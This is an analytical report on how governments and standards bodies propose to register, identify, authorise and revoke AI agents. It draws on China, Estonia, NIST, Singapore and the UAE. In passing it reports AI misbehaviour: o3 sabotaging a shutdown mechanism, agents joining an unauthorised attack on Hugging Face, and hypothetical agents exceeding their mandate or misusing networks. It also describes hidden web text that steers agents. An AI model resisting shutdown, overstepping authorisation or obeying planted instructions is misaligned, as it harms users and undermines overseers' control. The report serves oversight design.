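An agent offered to the public will usually need a filing, because it generates text like any chatbot. But the tests concern what a service writes, so a model could answer all 2,000 questions acceptably and still pay the wrong supplier when it acts as an agent. Agents that a company builds only for its own staff are outside the system, even if they have access to the company's bank account.

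### China's guidelines for agents

On 8 May 2026 China's main economic planning agency, its industry ministry and the CAC published joint guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, and list 19 settings in which the government wants agents used.

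The Chinese government wants wide adoption as well as control. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) lists privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour among the risks. It also cites the State Council's target that use of AI agents and new smart devices should exceed 70% by 2027.

The guidelines divide an agent's decisions into three classes. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes an English translation, lists them as decisions only the user can make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent can make autonomously. Users must be able to know about the autonomous decisions and have the final say over them. An agent must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

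Under these classes, the agent booking the flight to Madrid might compare fares on its own, ask before it pays, and leave the employee to decide whether to give the airline information about her health. But the guidelines do not assign any of these decisions to a class. They call for clearly defined boundaries without defining them, and the hard cases are in the middle. If the employee approves all fares under €300 in advance, a purchase at €280 could count as a decision she has authorised or as one the agent made autonomously. Her right to a final say would mean more if the agent had to tell her before paying than if it sent her the receipt.

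Supervision depends on what the agent is used for. For sensitive sectors and key industries, the guidelines direct the CAC and sector regulators to decide in which situations people may use agents. They can then require filing, testing and product recalls under existing laws and standards. For entertainment and office work, companies are to assess themselves and report information, while platforms and industry bodies are to do much of the supervision. Geopolitechs expects a financial risk-control agent or a medical assistant to face far heavier requirements than an office agent, which may mainly need user authorisation, privacy protection and logs.

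This would extend the register to the actions of some agents but leave it with little information about others. An agent that diagnoses patients could need a filing that covers its actions as well as its text, while an office agent with access to a firm's email might need only a self-assessment.

Another part of the guidelines, on registering agents themselves, tells the authorities to "explore" platforms that would manage agents' digital identities, let people search for agents and publish statements of what each one can do. The platforms would also support enquiries about an agent's developer, how it runs and which compliance certificates it has. Agents from different companies could use the platforms to find one another, so they would serve partly as commercial directories. The passage does not require agents to be registered in order to operate.

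Some secondary reports describe the guidelines as binding from 15 July 2026, apparently confusing them with China's separate rules on human-like AI interaction services, such as companion chatbots, which took effect on that date. The South China Morning Post covered those rules in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). Xinhua calls the May document "implementation guidelines" and gives no date of entry into force. Much of the wording also suggests a policy programme. It calls for officials to study, explore and encourage, and it relies on other laws for the power to require filings or recalls. Chinese companies have good reason to follow a joint document from three powerful agencies, but they could not use it to determine whether an agent needs a filing.

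### Estonia's agent code

Estonia wants websites and public services to be able to detect when they are dealing with somebody's agent, which they often cannot do now. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* describes a foreigner with Estonian e-residency who uses Anthropic's Claude to deal with the tax authority and manage his bank accounts. He steps in only occasionally, to enter his codes in Smart-ID, an app for proving one's identity online.

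In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved an advisory council's proposal for an "AI personal identification code". According to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), the government originally wanted people and companies to be able to limit what each agent could do. For example, one agent might only view data, while another could prepare a document or make payments up to a fixed sum. This would have put part of the agent's mandate into an official system, where the tax authority or a bank could check it.

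The name caused confusion because Estonia gives personal identification codes to people. Euronews used the term in its headline, *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026). By September the government had dropped the idea of giving software such a code, as ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* reported, and the person was to remain responsible for what the agent did. Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, now describes the agent code as an additional code that people register *for themselves*, so that information systems can distinguish them from a machine acting on their behalf.

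The scheme also became narrower after the first draft, which would have let companies register agents and let one person register several. Under the narrower version, only private individuals can register, with one agent each, and the government will decide later whether to go further. The codes would go into a central database that could be used to check which agent acts for whom.

These limits keep the first version simple but exclude many of the agents that most need identifying. The Madrid employer could not register its booking agent because the employer is a company. Someone who uses one agent for her tax return and another for her phone contract would have to choose between them or run both under the same code. If she ran both under the same code, the tax authority could see that a machine was acting for her, but not whether it was the one she had chosen for her tax return.

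The consultation on the bill lasted 12 days, according to Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026). The Government Office approved the bill by the deadline, but no ministry did. Legal experts, the Competition Authority and the Data Protection Inspectorate criticised it. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of comments, called the text deficient and contradictory, and warned that adopting it in its current form would be dangerous.

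Cybernetica's main technical objection concerns authentication. Estonians prove who they are online with an ID card or phone and a secret PIN. A code in a database proves much less, because anybody who learns the code can quote it. Cybernetica's development manager, Arne Ansper, told ERR News that registration "gives us nothing" unless the agent also has a strong tool for authenticating itself or signing documents. He said this tool must be as secure as an ID card, because otherwise an agent given all of a person's authority would become the easiest way to break into that person's digital life.

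Vahtras answers that registration is optional and creates no obligations for anyone. A working group is developing the technical side in parallel. If it concludes that agents cannot have their own authentication and signing functions, the amended law will go unused at minimal cost. She wants to change the law first because, in her experience, legislation often holds up new technology.

Her answer deals with the possibility that Estonia builds nothing, but Ansper worries more that it will build something too weak. Making the scheme optional does not remove that danger. A person who chose to register could still be harmed if a stranger impersonated her agent, and a bank that accepted agent codes could end up with a weaker check than it has today. The government could address much of the objection by writing the required level of security into the bill, even before engineers have decided how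 to achieve it.

Responsibility is also in dispute. The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications supports the bill's general direction but not the current draft. Its president, Ats Albre, gave the example of an entrepreneur who asks an agent to send business data to Statistics Estonia. He thought the draft did not make clear enough who is responsible for what, and he wants certainty that the person remains responsible. The government says it wants the same result, so this part of the disagreement is largely about drafting.

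The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026. It would amend the Public Information Act (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). According to the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости, the purpose is to distinguish a person's own acts from those of an agent, and to keep the agent's acts safe, controllable and linked to a particular person (*Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). The newspaper also reports that supporters call the plan bold, while critics call it a PR stunt.

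Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, still has to pass the bill. Vahtras had hoped to send it there by early November and amend the law by the end of the year. That timetable now looks tight. On 23 November, ERR News' *Opposition stalls 2027 budget and climate law debates* reported that only two sitting weeks would remain in 2026 after a recess, and that opposition parties were blocking committee agendas on the budget and the climate law. A general election is due in March 2027.

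### A register that people would want to join

Vahtras's bill lets people register but gives them little reason to. A person whose agent already logs in with her own Smart-ID gains little from telling the tax authority that software is acting for her. Werbach tries to solve this problem by offering more benefits to people who register and requiring more of them in return.

His design has three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, so that a court or a trading partner can refer to it. Standard registration gives the agent a defined legal form and legal protections meant to attract volunteers. Full registration requires a surety bond, which is money or a guarantee that can pay claims. It also requires a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes and that both people and software can read.

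Werbach would encourage people to register agents by limiting their liability, as company law does for founders. Registering a company creates a legal entity, and its founders usually risk only what they have invested in it. Courts could still hold the people behind a registered agent liable, just as they sometimes hold shareholders liable for abusing a company. Werbach also expects reliable records to help insurers price cover for agents, which would give people another reason to register.

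The bond addresses Riedl and Desai's point that an AI agent cannot pay for the losses it causes. But limited liability can leave victims only partly compensated, so the size of the bond would matter more than the existence of the register. If a registered agent causes €80,000 of damage and its bond pays €50,000, the victim may have to bear the remaining €30,000 unless a court looks past the registration and holds someone else liable.

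A voluntary scheme will also attract reputable operators first. An established travel company has a name to protect and can easily afford a bond, while someone who runs an agent to send fraudulent invoices has every reason to stay out. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent legal registry that links every AI system to at least one identified person or company, and argues that organisations should admit only registered agents to their systems. Businesses would then do much of the enforcement by refusing unregistered agents, which would put pressure on their operators to register. A proposal for a US register of consumer agents raises the related question of which agents websites should have to accept.

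### A thousand copies for ten minutes

Most registers are designed for things that last long enough for someone to look them up, but an AI agent may not. Suppose that Anna asks her agent to find a cheap removal firm. The agent starts a thousand copies of itself, and each asks one firm for a quote and shuts down after ten minutes. One copy accepts a quote of €900 without asking her. When the firm asks the next morning who will pay, that copy has already shut down.

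New York's register could at most provide the name of the company that trained the model. The EU database would probably have no relevant entry, because hiring a removal firm is not a high-risk use. Even for a high-risk task, a provider registers a system once, however many copies run, and the same is true of a filed service in China. Because these registers do not record individual copies, they can easily cover a thousand of them, but they would not help the removal firm find Anna.

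Estonia's code could help if the copies use it and the firm can verify it. If all thousand copies present Anna's code, the firm knows whom to contact. It does not need to know which copy made the booking, although Anna might want to know to find out what went wrong. She also could not withdraw the code from one faulty copy without cutting off the other 999. But if each copy counts as a separate agent, the limit of one agent per person leaves all thousand unregistered.

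*Law at the Speed of AI* defines an AI agent more broadly, to include a copy that an agent makes of itself and a system of several agents acting together. Under this definition, Anna's search would involve 1,002 agents: the original, the thousand copies and the group as a whole. At one minute per entry, an official would need almost 17 hours to register the copies, which would have been gone for most of that time. Software could make the entries in seconds, but the registry would fill up with records of agents that no longer exist. If 100,000 people ran searches like Anna's every day, the registry would gain 100 million entries a day.

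Copying could also leave a registered agent with too small a bond. Suppose Anna's agent had Werbach's full registration and a bond of €50,000. If every copy accepted a €900 quote, the total would be €900,000 and the bond would cover less than 6% of it. Each booking might look reasonable on its own, as the two €200 tickets to Madrid did. The bond would have to reflect the total that all the copies could commit to spend, or the original agent would need a spending limit shared with its copies.

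It would be more practical to register the original agent and require its operator to log when each copy started, what it was allowed to do and when it stopped. Company records work similarly, with a public register listing the company and the company keeping its own staff records. The removal firm would use the register to find the operator, and the operator would use the log to find the copy. But if Anna runs the agent on her laptop, she is the operator, and she may have no log or may delete it.

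Limits on resources could prevent some of these problems without a register. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think fears of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can restrict computing power, credit and access, or shut a system down. A cap of 20 copies would have made Anna's search slower and much easier to supervise. But such a cap works only while the copies run on computers that somebody controls. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research that Anthropic published in October 2026 on whether models can copy themselves without access to a data centre. It also treats unregistered agents that can replicate as an economic risk.

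ERR News reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together in July 2026, and 700 of them took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. Agents breaking into a system have no reason to show a registration code. A register would have kept them out only if Hugging Face had refused every unregistered visitor and the agents had been unable to bypass that check.

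## Agent identity, delegated authority and revocation

Even if Hugging Face had turned away every agent without a registration code, the attackers could have used someone else's code. A website needs proof that the code belongs to the agent presenting it, and that someone with the right to do so gave the agent its task. A credential can provide both, but Estonia's agent code, as planned so far, would provide only a name.

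### What an identifier identifies

Anna's removal firm wants to know which agent accepted its €900 quote. It could receive four correct answers, because an identifier can name a trained model, a product built on that model, one running copy of the product, or the person who delegated the task. Otsuka and colleagues warn that people who confuse these identities choose solutions that do not fit their problem.

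| The identifier names | Typical evidence | What the firm learns | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A model** | A digital fingerprint of the model's weights (its learned numerical values) | Which model wrote the acceptance | Who was using the model |
| **A deployed product** | The provider's description of the agent and its tools | Which company to complain to | Which customer set the task |
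| **A running instance** | A short-lived certificate for one running program | Which of the thousand copies accepted | Whether Anna had allowed it to |
| **The person behind it** | A credential that links the agent to Anna | Who may have to pay | Which copy made the mistake |

Evidence about models and products is often weak. Many developers publish a model card, which describes a model's training data, intended uses and test results. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that a card offers no cryptographic proof that the model running is the one it describes. A product can also change while keeping the same name, because its operator can rewrite the agent's standing instructions or add tools.

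Engineers are better at identifying running programs. SPIFFE, an open framework that many cloud systems use, checks a program's properties before giving it a short-lived certificate. A thousand copies of the program can each get one without anyone enrolling them by hand. The certificate proves that a trusted program is running, but it does not cover the emails and web pages the program has read.

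Two identifiers would serve the removal firm best, one for Anna and one for the copy. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) similarly proposes giving each instance, such as a single chat session, an ID linked to information about the wider system. An investigator could then find out whom to contact about that session.

### How many agents are there?

It is not always clear what should count as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that accepts its AI assistant's offer to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the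 agent named in the logs.

The assistant and its copies could be one agent, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues describe six obstacles to counting:

- Swarms of copies may work so closely together that their goals are hard to separate.
- Models from different companies can cooperate as a single unit.
- An agent can gradually acquire new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original remains.
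- Some instances exist for seconds and others for years.
- A copy may inherit the weights alone, or the instructions and the conversation as well, and two copies may have equal claims to be the original.
- Outsiders have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and two agents can behave alike for different reasons.

How much this matters depends on whom the law is meant to hold responsible. Arbel and colleagues define "thin" identity as a link between an AI system's action and a human principal. "Thick" identity identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Chan and colleagues' IDs could provide thin identity, which is enough to find Anna and ask her for €900.

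Arbel and colleagues also want thick identity, because they think the law will have to penalise agents directly. They compare an agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits a murder. If the law could punish only Wal-Mart, it would not deter the employee, who is best placed to prevent the crime. An AI agent likewise makes many decisions that its user never sees, and it changes its plans when their consequences change. A penalty can affect those plans only if it reaches the right agent, so the law must be able to tell agents apart.

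In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. But the same sentence in the prompt also warned the models that they would never run again, so the test could not separate the effects of the two statements.

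The legal scholar Jack Balkin argues instead that the law only needs to divide rights and duties among human beings. Arbel and colleagues answer that punishing a person who could not have prevented the harm achieves little. Their answer underrates the user's control, because a person who cannot watch every action can still decide whether to use an agent at all, which product to buy and how much money to give it, and liability would influence each of those decisions.

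### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to provide both kinds of identity. People would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose who owned it. As in Werbach's proposal, the owners would have limited liability, though courts could set the limit aside in cases of fraud or inadequate funding.

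An A-corp would act through a secret cryptographic key. Whichever AI system held the key could bind the A-corp and issue tokens with narrower powers to other systems. In the household example, the assistant could let one copy inspect the network settings, another research paid services without buying any, and a third spend up to $100. A seller would check the token without needing to know how many agents were involved.

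A public registry would hold the information needed to verify the tokens, and could list their limits. Any transaction beyond those limits would fail, like a card payment over the cardholder's limit. If Anna's copies had carried tokens that covered only requests for quotes, the removal firm's system would have rejected the €900 acceptance at once, and the firm would not have had to look for Anna the next morning.

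The A-corp is meant to provide thick identity through incentives. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and it would get them through an A-corp. It would therefore share the A-corp's main key only with systems whose goals it trusted, and give others limited tokens. An A-corp that shared its key carelessly would soon lose its assets. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave as coherent agents, without anyone having to determine how many AI systems each one contains.

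The link to a human owner is the more convincing half of the proposal because the technology already exists, and browsers verify websites through a chain of certificates in much the same way. The legal step is also small, since Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that software helps to govern.

The prediction about coherent goals is much less certain. Competition removes a badly run A-corp only after it has lost its money, and its customers may have lost money too by then. An A-corp that profits from harm nobody detects would survive. The main key would also be very valuable to a thief, because the law would treat anything done with it as the A-corp's own act. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside his role, but an A-corp could not argue this about one of its AI systems.

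### A duty to carry credentials and a duty to check them

Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to be enough. People can be harmed by agents they never chose to deal with, just as a pedestrian cannot choose which company's vehicle hits her. Some agents will lie about their registration, some buyers will prefer anonymous sellers, and some businesses would rather not check. The paper therefore proposes a legal requirement that AI agents taking economically significant actions belong to a registered A-corp and present its credentials, and that businesses and platforms check those credentials.

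Requiring agents to carry credentials does not work well unless businesses must also check them, because if nobody checks, a forged credential works as well as a real one. A duty to check also depends on a duty to register, since businesses would otherwise have to turn away legitimate unregistered agents or ignore the rule. Arbel and colleagues suggest making businesses that fail to check jointly liable for the harm, shutting unregistered agents out of the financial system, and penalising anyone who presents false credentials. A narrower version would apply only in areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

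Under the proposal for A-corps, a seller would not ordinarily learn who was behind one, just as a shop accepts a card without needing the bank's records on its holder. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal's plan to record changes of ownership publicly, since a seller could presumably look up the owner.

The duty to check also has a practical gap, because a business can ask for an agent's credentials only if it knows it is dealing with an agent. If Anna's agent logs in with her password, the business may think it is dealing with Anna herself.

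### Delegation step by step

The employee who needs to be in Madrid on Thursday could delegate the booking to her firm's agent without giving it her password. The process would have five steps:

1. The employee logs in to the firm's identity system and confirms the login on her phone.
2. The system issues the agent a credential. It names the employee and the agent, covers one return ticket to Madrid for up to €300, and expires on Thursday.
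3. The agent presents the credential to the airline when it tries to buy the ticket.
4. The airline checks that the agent is the one named, that the credential covers this purchase, and that it has neither expired nor been revoked (withdrawn early).
5. The airline and the firm each log the purchase, the agent that made it and the credential it used.

The checks in step 4 catch different problems. A €340 ticket fails the scope check, and a Friday purchase fails the validity check. A stolen credential should fail the identity check, but many systems use bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) finalised guidelines in September on keeping such tokens away from attackers.

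An agent's log has to connect each action to the task it served. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of agents that checked the identity of consumer credit applicants. The system logged the agents' tool use, but investigators could not match the entries to individual applicants. This matters in the United States, where a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific reasons. When one agent relies on material that another selected, it may also be unclear which of them determined the outcome.

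### Why a borrowed login defeats every step

Suppose the employee gives the agent her airline password instead. The agent can then impersonate her by logging in at any time, so a login no longer shows that she is present. Because nobody has issued the agent a limited credential, it can do everything she can do in her account, including changing her passport details or spending her air miles.

The agent then passes the airline's checks for the wrong reasons. It uses the employee's identity, it has access to her whole account, and its password stays valid until someone changes it. The log records that she bought the ticket. To stop the agent, she has to change her password, which also cuts off any other software that uses it.

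Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat AI agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, shared or borrowed credentials make it impossible to tell what acted, for whom and with what authority.

An account made for software can be just as bad if its permissions are too broad. At the lender that Guda and colleagues describe, the identity system had no procedure for limiting an account to one agent's task, so staff gave agents accounts that could do far more than any of their tasks required. Auditors found these unjustified permissions and counted them as a control failure, even though nobody had attacked the system.

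### Authority must shrink as it passes along

Suppose the booking agent hands parts of its job to two other agents, letting one read fares and the other pay a particular airline up to €280 before noon. Each handover can narrow the set of permitted actions but never widen it, so no agent in the chain can do something that the human principal did not authorise. Otsuka and colleagues call this principle scope attenuation.

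The first agent may take only actions that the principal permits, and each agent may pass on only actions that it may take itself. Expiry follows the same rule, so an agent whose credential ends on Thursday cannot give another agent one that lasts until Friday.

The second agent may already have broader rights of its own. Suppose the payment agent also works for the finance department and can pay any supplier up to €5,000. If the booking agent asks it to buy a €900 seat, the payment agent's account allows the purchase but the employee's mandate does not. The system should permit only what both allow. If the purchase went through, the payment agent would be what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a program that uses its broad rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

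Shared budgets need a further rule, because two helpers with a limit of €300 each could spend €600 between them. The booking agent could split the money, giving €200 to one and €100 to the other, or let both spend from the same €300 and keep a running total. Splitting is simpler but can leave one helper €10 short while the other has money to spare. A running total avoids this, but the helpers must check it before every payment.

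Narrow permissions do not stop an agent from revealing sensitive information by combining data from several sources. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how a firm should judge the sensitivity of such combined data. For example, an employee may be allowed to see both the meeting calendar and the plan for moving desks. An agent that compares them might work out who is about to lose their job, which the firm meant to keep from her. This could happen even if every credential in the chain were suitably narrow.

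### What existing standards can do

Most current work builds on OAuth, the standard behind the screen where you choose whether to let an app read your calendar. If you agree, an authorisation server gives the app a token without revealing your password. The calendar service accepts the token only for the access you approved.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single handover of authority well but does not cover longer chains of agents. One extension can list the earlier agents in a chain, but the receiving system is supposed to consider only the principal and the latest agent when it makes its decision. Typical OAuth permissions are also broad. They may let an agent edit a calendar but have no way to limit it to moving Thursday's meeting.

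OAuth is one of several standards that Booth and colleagues are considering. The table combines their descriptions with Otsuka and colleagues' assessment, which also covers Google's A2A protocol.

| Standard | What it does | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| **OAuth** | Issues tokens with limited access | Chains of several agents |
| **OpenID Connect** | Tells a service who has logged in | The decision on what an agent may do |
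| **SPIFFE** | Identifies running programs | Permissions |
| **Model Context Protocol (MCP)** | Connects agents to tools and data | Identity and permissions, for which it uses OAuth |
| **A2A** | Lets agents find one another and verify their descriptions | Permissions |
| **SCIM** | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Logins and permissions |
| **NGAC** | Applies detailed access rules that can change with events | Proof of who is asking |

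Asking a person to approve each step would fill some of the gaps, but only for slow agents. An agent that takes two actions a second would send its user 7,200 approval requests an hour. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members maintain OpenID Connect, told NIST that people and agents expect detailed control from identity systems that are still maturing.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* extends OAuth and OpenID Connect with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another the agent, and the third, a delegation token, records what the user allows the agent to do. The paper also suggests translating a user's instructions from ordinary language into access rules that a person can inspect. This would make the instructions easier to enforce, but any mistake in the translation would be enforced too.

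### NIST's work on agents

NIST does not license agents, and private firms are generally free to ignore its guidance. The guidance has influence because companies and federal agencies adopt it. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. They asked how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

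The paper focused on agents inside organisations and left out external agents from untrusted sources for now. This made the project manageable, but it excluded cases like the airline and the removal firm, which have to deal with agents that other people run.

NIST received more than 600 responses. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that agents need a strong identity foundation, and NIST described many of the weaknesses as ones that have troubled identity systems for decades. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presented ten principles that cover both consumer and business uses.

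According to Biometric Update's summary of the principles, each agent should have its own identity, which an investigator can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should become involved when the stakes rise. The system should also keep a record that the agent cannot alter. Another principle is that an agent's reasoning should not affect its permissions. If a model concludes that it needs the payroll database, for example, that conclusion should have no bearing on whether it gets access.

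NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a talk on 10 November, still described the demonstration as a planned project. NIST intends to finish with a practical guide that includes working examples. Until then, firms can aim for the listed properties but have no tested design to copy.

### Revoking a credential

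A credential can keep working after its issuer has revoked it. Many tokens carry a digital signature and an expiry time, and a receiving system can check both without contacting the issuer. Revocation changes neither, so the system will accept a revoked token until it expires unless the system also checks with the issuer or receives an updated list of revoked tokens.

Suppose an agent takes two actions a second on a credential that lasts 60 minutes. After five minutes, its operator notices that it is cancelling the wrong orders and revokes the credential. By then the agent has taken 600 actions. It can take 6,600 more in the remaining 55 minutes if the receiving system never checks whether the credential has been revoked. If the system checks every minute, the agent can take at most 120 more.

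In general, the maximum number of actions an agent can take after its authority is revoked is its rate of action multiplied by the time left on its credential or the time between revocation checks, whichever is shorter.

| How often the receiving system checks | Most actions after revocation | Checks in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 6,600 | 0 |
| **Every minute** | 120 | 60 |
| **Every ten seconds** | 20 | 360 |
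| **Before every action** | 0, apart from any already under way | 7,200 |

Frequent revocation checks take time and make the receiving system depend on the issuer. If the issuer's server goes down, the receiving system has to stop every agent or let them continue unchecked. A sensible compromise might be to let agents keep reading data during an outage but block payments and deletions.

Issuers can also make credentials expire sooner. With a five-minute credential, the agent could take at most 600 more actions even if nobody checked for revocation, because the issuer would refuse to renew it. Short-lived credentials suit an agent that is always connected to its issuer better than one that has to work through an outage.

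Delegation can multiply the damage. Suppose the agent has given ten helpers credentials that expire when its own does, and each helper works at the same speed as the agent. If the helpers' credentials stay valid after the agent's is revoked, they can take 66,000 actions in the remaining 55 minutes. The issuer needs a record of which credentials came from which, so that revoking one also revokes all credentials derived from it. A firm's inventory of agents can help find helpers missing from that record.

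Revocation does not reverse anything either. The operator still has to restore the wrongly cancelled orders, including those from the first five minutes.

### What a valid credential cannot show

The employee's meeting in Madrid is on Thursday morning, but her agent buys a €280 ticket for a flight that lands on Thursday evening. The airline confirms the agent's identity, the price is within the limit and the credential is valid, so the purchase passes every check even though the ticket is useless to her. A credential can show that she delegated the booking, but not that the agent understood what she wanted.

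It also cannot show that the agent wasn't manipulated. A travel site could contain hidden text telling agents to choose an expensive flexible fare. If that fare costs €299, the agent can buy it without exceeding its mandate. The agent's program, model and credential are the same as before, and only what it has read is different.

The lender that Guda and colleagues describe tried to reduce this risk by extracting the necessary details from applicants' documents and not showing the model the documents. A cleverly written entry in one of the extracted fields could still have reached the model. If such an entry had changed a decision, the lender might also have given the applicant an inaccurate reason for refusing credit.

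In one of the lender's most serious failures, which involved no attacker, the agents consulted an out-of-date policy that someone had left in their document store, so they demanded extra identity checks from customers who no longer needed them. An internal audit found the mistake, which a credential check would have missed because the agents were allowed to read the store.

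## How organisations approve agents, and the agents they did not approve

The lender might have avoided its mistake if someone had been responsible for what its agents read. An organisation can name that person when it approves an agent, but staff also start agents that nobody has approved.

### From request to retirement

Suppose the firm in the Madrid example has not approved its booking agent yet. A careful approval procedure would have ten steps:

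1. The travel manager requests the agent and becomes its named owner.
2. She states its purpose, which is to book business trips. Paying suppliers would need a new request.
3. She lists the data and tools it needs, such as the staff calendar and the company card, and leaves out the personnel files.
4. The risk team gives the agent a risk class, based on how much harm a mistake could cause and whether the firm could reverse it.
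5. Engineers test whether it books the right trips and refuses the wrong ones.
6. The firm issues the agent its own credentials, limited to the listed data and tools.
7. The IT department enters the agent in an inventory, with its owner, purpose, permissions and next review date.
8. One department uses the agent first, while staff monitor what it does.
9. The owner reviews the approval on the set date and after any important change.
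10. When nobody needs the agent any more, the firm switches it off, revokes its credentials and records the removal.

Most of these steps follow advice in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, regulates Singapore's telecoms and media industries. It launched the framework in January 2026 and added more examples from companies in May.

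An agent's owner can share the work with others. PwC Singapore has a system of agents that drafts sections of internal reports. Its owner is accountable for whether the system suits the job and has proper oversight. A technology risk team advises on access, the developers maintain the system, and staff must check a draft before they use it.

The risk class determines how much the agent can do alone. Dayos, a software company, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Before the launch, the company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of tickets without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining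 10%, which include security changes.

Dayos puts access requests in its lowest risk class because staff can reverse them. Staff can withdraw access that the agent should not have granted, but they cannot undo what someone read in the meantime. A firm that sorts actions by reversibility needs to consider whether the consequences can be reversed, as well as the access setting.

Testing should include attempts to make the agent break its limits. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, wanted to know whether its internal agent kept departments' data apart. Consultants logged in through seven accounts with different access rights and tried to get the agent to reveal figures that each account was not allowed to see. They might, for instance, use a property account to ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

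Human approval also needs checking, because a reviewer who accepts everything adds little protection. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers have stopped reading the proposals, but it would also be low if the proposals were good. A firm could tell the difference by planting a few proposals that any attentive reviewer would reject.

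IMDA's advice on updates partly answers whether an agent stays approved when its model changes. IMDA suggests that a new model may need a full governance review, while a small change to the agent's prompt may need only a light one. That is sensible for most changes, but the wording of a prompt can matter more than the model, as it did when the personnel manager asked an office agent to rank job applicants. Firms would do better to base the level of review on what the agent will do after the change.

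### Singapore's framework and the UAE's control tower

Singapore leaves each organisation to decide how to approve agents. Its framework for agentic AI is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA advises organisations to issue agents' identities from one central system and track them there, but the government does not ask for a copy of these records.

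In October 2026 Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI, said that every agent a federal body deploys must connect to a central "control tower". According to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, the tower logs each agent's actions and reasoning. AI systems and people continuously audit the logs to check that agents stay within their authority.

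The UAE also decides beforehand which services are suitable for AI. Al Olama said that officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. In the other 30%, the risk of a mistake was higher than the government would accept. WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) reports that he also called any effect on "human life and livelihood" a red line. One of the government's first agents works on tax auditing, which can affect a person's livelihood, so the line presumably depends on whether an agent makes the decision or helps an official make it.

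With a central log rather than separate inventories, an auditor can see when the same supplier's agent makes the same mistake in three ministries. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain its actions, so an auditor should give more weight to what the agent did than to its logged reasoning.

Neither country's approach will find an agent that nobody declares. A UAE official who builds an agent without connecting it to the control tower breaks the rule, but the tower has no log of that agent. The government could close much of this gap by making the connection automatic on the computers where agents run. On 25 November the Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can develop and run agents, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). Gulf News' *UAE's next AI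 leap* gives a target of having at least 90% of agentic systems within secure government infrastructure, so up to a tenth could still run elsewhere.

A log also does not determine what an agent is allowed to do. In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, McMullen calls the control tower a serious step but argues that each agent also needs a verifiable identity, and authority that the state can withdraw everywhere at once. McMullen runs a company that sells such controls, though NIST asks for much the same in its principles for agents.

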